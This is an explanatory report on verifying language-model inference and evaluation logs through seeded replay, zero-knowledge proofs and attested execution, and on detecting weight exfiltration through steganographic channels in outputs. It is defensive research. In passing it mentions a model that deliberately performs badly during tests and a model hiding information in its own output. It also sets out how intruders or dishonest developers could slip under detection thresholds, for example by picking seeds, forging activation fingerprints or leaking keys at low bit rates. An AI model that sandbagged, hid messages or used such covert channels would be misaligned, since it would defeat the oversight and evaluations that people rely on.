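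*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different outputs. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Roy Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with a fixed seed and mapped where the answers split. At about 95% of the points on the map, every run that reached that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on a machine they controlled.

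Special software can remove much of this variation if the model, program and hardware stay the same. Commercial services often mix different hardware and software, so a checker has to allow for some legitimate differences.

### Seeded replay

*Seeded replay* means re-running a prompt on a trusted machine with the same random seed and comparing the outputs. Karvonen and colleagues developed a version that tolerates rounding differences:

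1. The developer and the checker agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the temperature and the method of choosing tokens.
2. The checker runs the model on trusted hardware to learn how large the honest differences are.
3. The developer's server answers prompts and records each prompt, answer and seed.
4. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the trusted copy together. One pass gives the logits at every position. Because the trusted copy always reads the recorded text, one mismatch doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison.
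5. The checker recreates the random numbers from the seed and finds the token $\hat t$ that the trusted copy would have chosen. It then measures how far the recorded token $t^*$ fell short:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

6. The checker limits extreme values, averages $\delta$ over many tokens and raises a flag if the average is above the honest range.

If the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. For a near-tie it is small, such as 0.01 in the example above. A token that the model was unlikely to produce gives a much larger value.

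The tests covered three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each model and setting. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the server secretly used a version rounded to four bits, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish it almost perfectly from the real model. Subtler changes, such as rounding only the numbers the model stores about earlier text, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

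The method was weaker on the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. It could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens. It caught both when the checker's hardware and software matched the server's. Combining the scores in a way that gives more weight to rare large gaps also worked.

When checking a log, the checker should look at the largest individual gaps as well as the average. If someone changed a 20-token sentence in a 44,000-token transcript, perhaps to turn a refusal into an acceptance, the average would barely move.

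Replay can also expose unintended faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so that it sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. A genuine log recorded during such a fault would still misrepresent the model.

Replaying a random sample of 299 transcripts to check them, the size worked out earlier for finding a 1% problem, might cost tens of dollars in computing. The sample contains about 13 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the price of writing at a few dollars per million tokens. Replaying is faster than writing because the process reads each finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast.

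Replay has some awkward requirements, though:

- **The checker needs the weights.** Anyone can replay an open model, but the evaluator in London can't replay a closed one. The evaluator would have to trust the developer's own replay, watch it on the developer's premises or ask for it to run in a TEE. In each case, someone should compare the hash of the trusted copy with the manifest.
- **The checker needs the unredacted text.** Each token depends on everything before it, so replay has to use the original log inside the secured environment.
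- **Nobody should be able to pick a convenient seed.** A developer that can choose the seed can try hundreds of them and keep the best answer, and the replay would match perfectly. The evaluator should set the seeds, or both sides should agree on a rule that fixes them before the test.
- **Recorded inputs may be false.** If a transcript contains the output of a tool, a match shows how the model would respond to that output. It can't show that the tool really returned it.

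Karvonen and colleagues also had not tested *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft tokens that the larger model accepts or rejects. A service that uses it would need its own version of the check.

If the seeds are unavailable, a checker can use the model's internal activations. The server sends a compressed fingerprint of the activations with each answer, and the checker compares it with a fingerprint from the trusted copy. This method detected four-bit rounding after two tokens. However, a dishonest developer could write any text, run the real model over it and send matching fingerprints, because a match shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it.

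### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights. For a language model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights.
2. Both sides agree on a precise description of the model's computation, usually in whole numbers, including how it rounds.
3. The developer runs the model and records the intermediate values.
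4. Software turns these into a proof that every step followed from the one before and that the weights match the commitment.
5. The evaluator checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model.

Checking is cheap because a random test can expose an error almost anywhere. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives a third, $C$. If each table has 5,000 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes 125 billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, $r$, and test whether

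$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes only 75 million. If $C$ is wrong and the numbers in $r$ come from a large enough range, the test will almost certainly fail. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random tests and also hide the numbers from the checker.

The evaluator needs to know that the commitment is to the right weights, and it has to trust the cryptography and the proof software, but not a chip maker or whoever runs the server. The proof must also cover the choice of tokens, including the seed, or it will show only that the model computed certain logits.

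The obstacle has been the computation needed to make the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM (2024) on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183 kB proof, which the recipient could check in 2.4 seconds. Two other studies used much smaller models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the model into pieces and produces a separate proof of under 4 kB for each, but it reports tests only up to the width of the smallest GPT-2.

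GPU systems have become much faster. *Sable* (2026), from November, compares them by proving time per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second):

| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.56 per active parameter | Yes |

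A thousand tokens would take about 390 seconds with zkLLM and 15 to 24 seconds with Sable, although Sable ran on a much more powerful GPU. The figures for FlashProve are second-hand and come from a text of only 1,024 tokens. Part of the work grows faster than the length of the text, so longer transcripts would take more time per token.

*Sable*'s figure implies that zkLLM's 803-second proving time covers roughly 2,000 tokens together. If the developer proves a finished 2,000-token answer in one pass, as in a replay, the proof should therefore take about 13 minutes. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an older estimate of about 18 days, which assumes 803 seconds for every token.

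That would still be slow for a frontier model. Suppose the example model used a tenth of its trillion parameters for each token. At FlashProve's speed on one machine, proving one transcript of 44,000 tokens would take about 41 minutes and proving the whole log about nine months, not counting the extra time needed for long texts. Proving a sample of 299 transcripts would take at least eight and a half days. This is feasible for an important result but too slow for routine use. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen, who works on such proofs at the University of Illinois, thinks recent progress makes real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

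A less compute-intensive alternative is to check only a small part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12. But the developer also has to reveal the weights on that path, and each proof contains about 1.7 MB of weights and supporting hashes. If every proof used a different path, proofs for 10,000 transcripts could release up to 17 GB of this data, which rules the method out for a developer that wants to keep its weights secret.

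### Genuine results from a bad test

| Method | Whom or what the evaluator has to trust | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Attested execution | The hardware maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Llama 3.1 8B at four bits; Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the 2026 pilot, size undisclosed |
| Seeded replay | Whoever runs the trusted copy | 32 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the proof software and the commitment to the weights | 13 billion parameters with zkLLM; more with FlashProve |

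The 32-billion-parameter model is Qwen3-32B, which Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed in a later study.

Replaying a random sample inside a TEE is probably the most practical choice for a closed frontier model today. The evaluator should choose the sample after the developer has committed to the full log, so that the developer can't prepare only the transcripts it expects to be checked. Such systems would also benefit developers by revealing an insider who tampered with a deployed model. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would sign outputs to tie them to one set of weights.

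None of these methods shows that the test was well chosen. A TEE will sign a perfect score on ten questions whether they are easy or hard, and if a model deliberately performs badly during tests, its low score will still be authentic. These methods also can't reveal bad runs that a developer left out, so the developer still has to register the test plan and every run in advance.

### Limiting hidden data

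An intruder who controls the server that runs a model could try to steal the weights by hiding them in the model's answers. Seeded replay can limit this because fixing the seed leaves very few valid tokens at each step. If the trusted copy's replay allows only one token and the server returns it, that token carries no hidden data.

Rinberg and colleagues turned this into a defence in November 2025. Their system records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model and code versions. A separate verification server replays a random selection, and the security team investigates any large differences.

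At each position $t$, the verification server accepts a set of tokens $A_t$ that honest rounding differences could plausibly have produced. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to choose from that set, so the total number of hidden bits is at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

A position with only one acceptable token can carry no information, because $\log_2 1 = 0$, while a position with two can carry one bit. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, which would allow an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 if the server could return any token.

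The guarantee therefore limits how fast an undetected intruder can steal. It doesn't promise to catch one, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs the right code, and the intruder can't use it as another way out.
- The record of prompts, answers and seeds is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the server will replay.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds.
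- Every answer responds to a real request, and the intruder has no other channel, such as the timing of the answers.

The tests covered four models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of what an unmonitored server could send. By the paper's estimate, stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one, or about 50 days if the weights were compressed fourfold. The check was slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens, and nobody has reported results for anything as long as a 44,000-token transcript.

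The paper gives its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as $10^{-2}$ (1%) in the abstract and $10^{-2}\%$ (0.01%) in the list of contributions. A log of 440 million tokens would produce 4.4 million false alarms at the first rate and 44,000 at the second. Even 44,000 is far too many to investigate one by one, so the security team needs a way to combine weak evidence from many tokens, which Rinberg and colleagues left to whoever operates the system.

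### Adding up evidence across responses

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a way to do this in October 2026. One of them, Warr, works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the earlier paper. Their test checks each complete response and accumulates evidence across responses. It is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring continues.

Just counting mismatches would not work. Across the four models in the study, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one. But honest mismatches are concentrated in near-ties. Between 10% and 40% of tokens mismatched where the two best candidates were closest, compared with fewer than 0.1% where they were furthest apart. The test therefore takes account of how close the choice was:

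1. While the server is known to be honest, the team collects 125 responses and uses them to set seven thresholds for the gap between the two best candidates.
2. It collects another 125 honest responses and counts how many contain a mismatch at or above each threshold. From each count it calculates a cautious upper limit, $q$, for the honest rate.
3. Monitoring begins with an evidence score of 1 for each threshold. After every response, the program multiplies the score by

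$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The program sets $\lambda$, the size of the bet, using earlier responses only.

4. The program averages the seven scores and raises the alarm if the average reaches 200.

Suppose $q$ is 20% and $\lambda$ is 1. A response with a qualifying mismatch multiplies the score by 1.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. If honest responses trigger the event 20% of the time, the average multiplier is

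$$0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$$

so the score has no tendency to rise. If an intruder pushes the rate up to 60%, the score will typically reach 200 after about 20 responses.

The program is like a gambler who starts with $1, never gets better than fair odds, and so has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching $200, no matter how long the game lasts. That chance accounts for half of the 1% false-alarm limit. The other half allows for the possibility that the calibration sample made the honest rate look too low.

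The limit holds only if later traffic resembles the calibration traffic. A new GPU, a software update or a different mix of prompts can invalidate it. Evaluation prompts about pathogens or cyberattacks are very unlike the ordinary conversations in the study, so to verify evaluation logs, a developer would need to calibrate the test on honest runs of the evaluation itself.

The study simulated two kinds of intruder, one without access to the seed and a stronger one who knew it and could make the deviations look like ordinary rounding differences. For each setting, it drew 1,000 sequences of 250 responses:

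| Model | Intruder without the seed: detected, and median number of responses | Intruder with the seed: hidden bits per token, and share of sequences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100%, after 6 | 0.007: 0%; 0.018: 46%; 0.036: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100%, after 10 | 0.010: 0%; 0.024: 0%; 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100%, after 9 | 0.010: 6%; 0.026: 100%; 0.047: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100%, after 14 | 0.007: 0%; 0.017: 0%; 0.030: 0% |

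The test raised no false alarms in any honest sequence, but all 1,000 sequences for each model reused the same 250 responses, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The mathematics supports the 1% limit better than the experiment does.

Most of the misses are on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two mixture-of-experts models. Both have more honest mismatches, which makes an intruder harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recommend calibrating each installation separately.

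They also tried the earlier classifier from Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. It gave false alarms in at least 98% of honest sequences on every model and never detected the intruder without the seed. This is strong evidence against using the classifier this way, but its designers had not proposed a rule for when to raise an alarm.

### Bulk weights and small secrets

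At 0.03 bits per token, a rate the test missed completely on Qwen3-30B-A3B, stealing the 1 TB weights would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{0.03} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}$$

That is about 600,000 logs the size of the example. At 200 logs a year, the theft would take 3,000 years, or 750 if the thief compressed the weights fourfold. A busy commercial service is more exposed. If it sends out 1 TB of text a day, the theft would take a little over three years, or about ten months with the same compression. A cap on outbound data can slow the theft further.

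A 256-bit encryption key is a very different target:

$$\frac{256}{0.03} \approx 8{,}500 \text{ tokens}$$

This is about a fifth of one transcript. The 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained around 70,000 tokens, enough to carry eight such keys without raising an alarm.

Such checks protect bulk weights far better than small secrets, which can leak before the test detects anything. On Qwen3-32B, the test typically caught the intruder without the seed after nine responses, but at the estimated rate those responses could have carried nearly three keys.

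Keys and passwords should not be on the server that runs the model. If an alarm goes off, the team should cancel every credential the server could have reached, even if nobody can find one in the text. The team can also hold each answer until the check is complete. Rinberg and colleagues suggest generating a new answer when one fails, which suits a commercial service. For an evaluation log, the team should keep the failed transcript and investigate it, because replacing it would change the evidence.

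Withholding token probabilities from users, as some commercial interfaces already do, would also help, because the simulated attacks needed them to recover the hidden data. A slower attack could probably work without them. An evaluator who has negotiated access would still receive the probabilities, so the developer should monitor that connection more closely.

Replay also can't detect information that the model itself hides in its output, because the trusted copy has the same weights and would produce the same tokens. Rewriting the text in different words might destroy the hidden message, but the evaluator in London needs the original wording.
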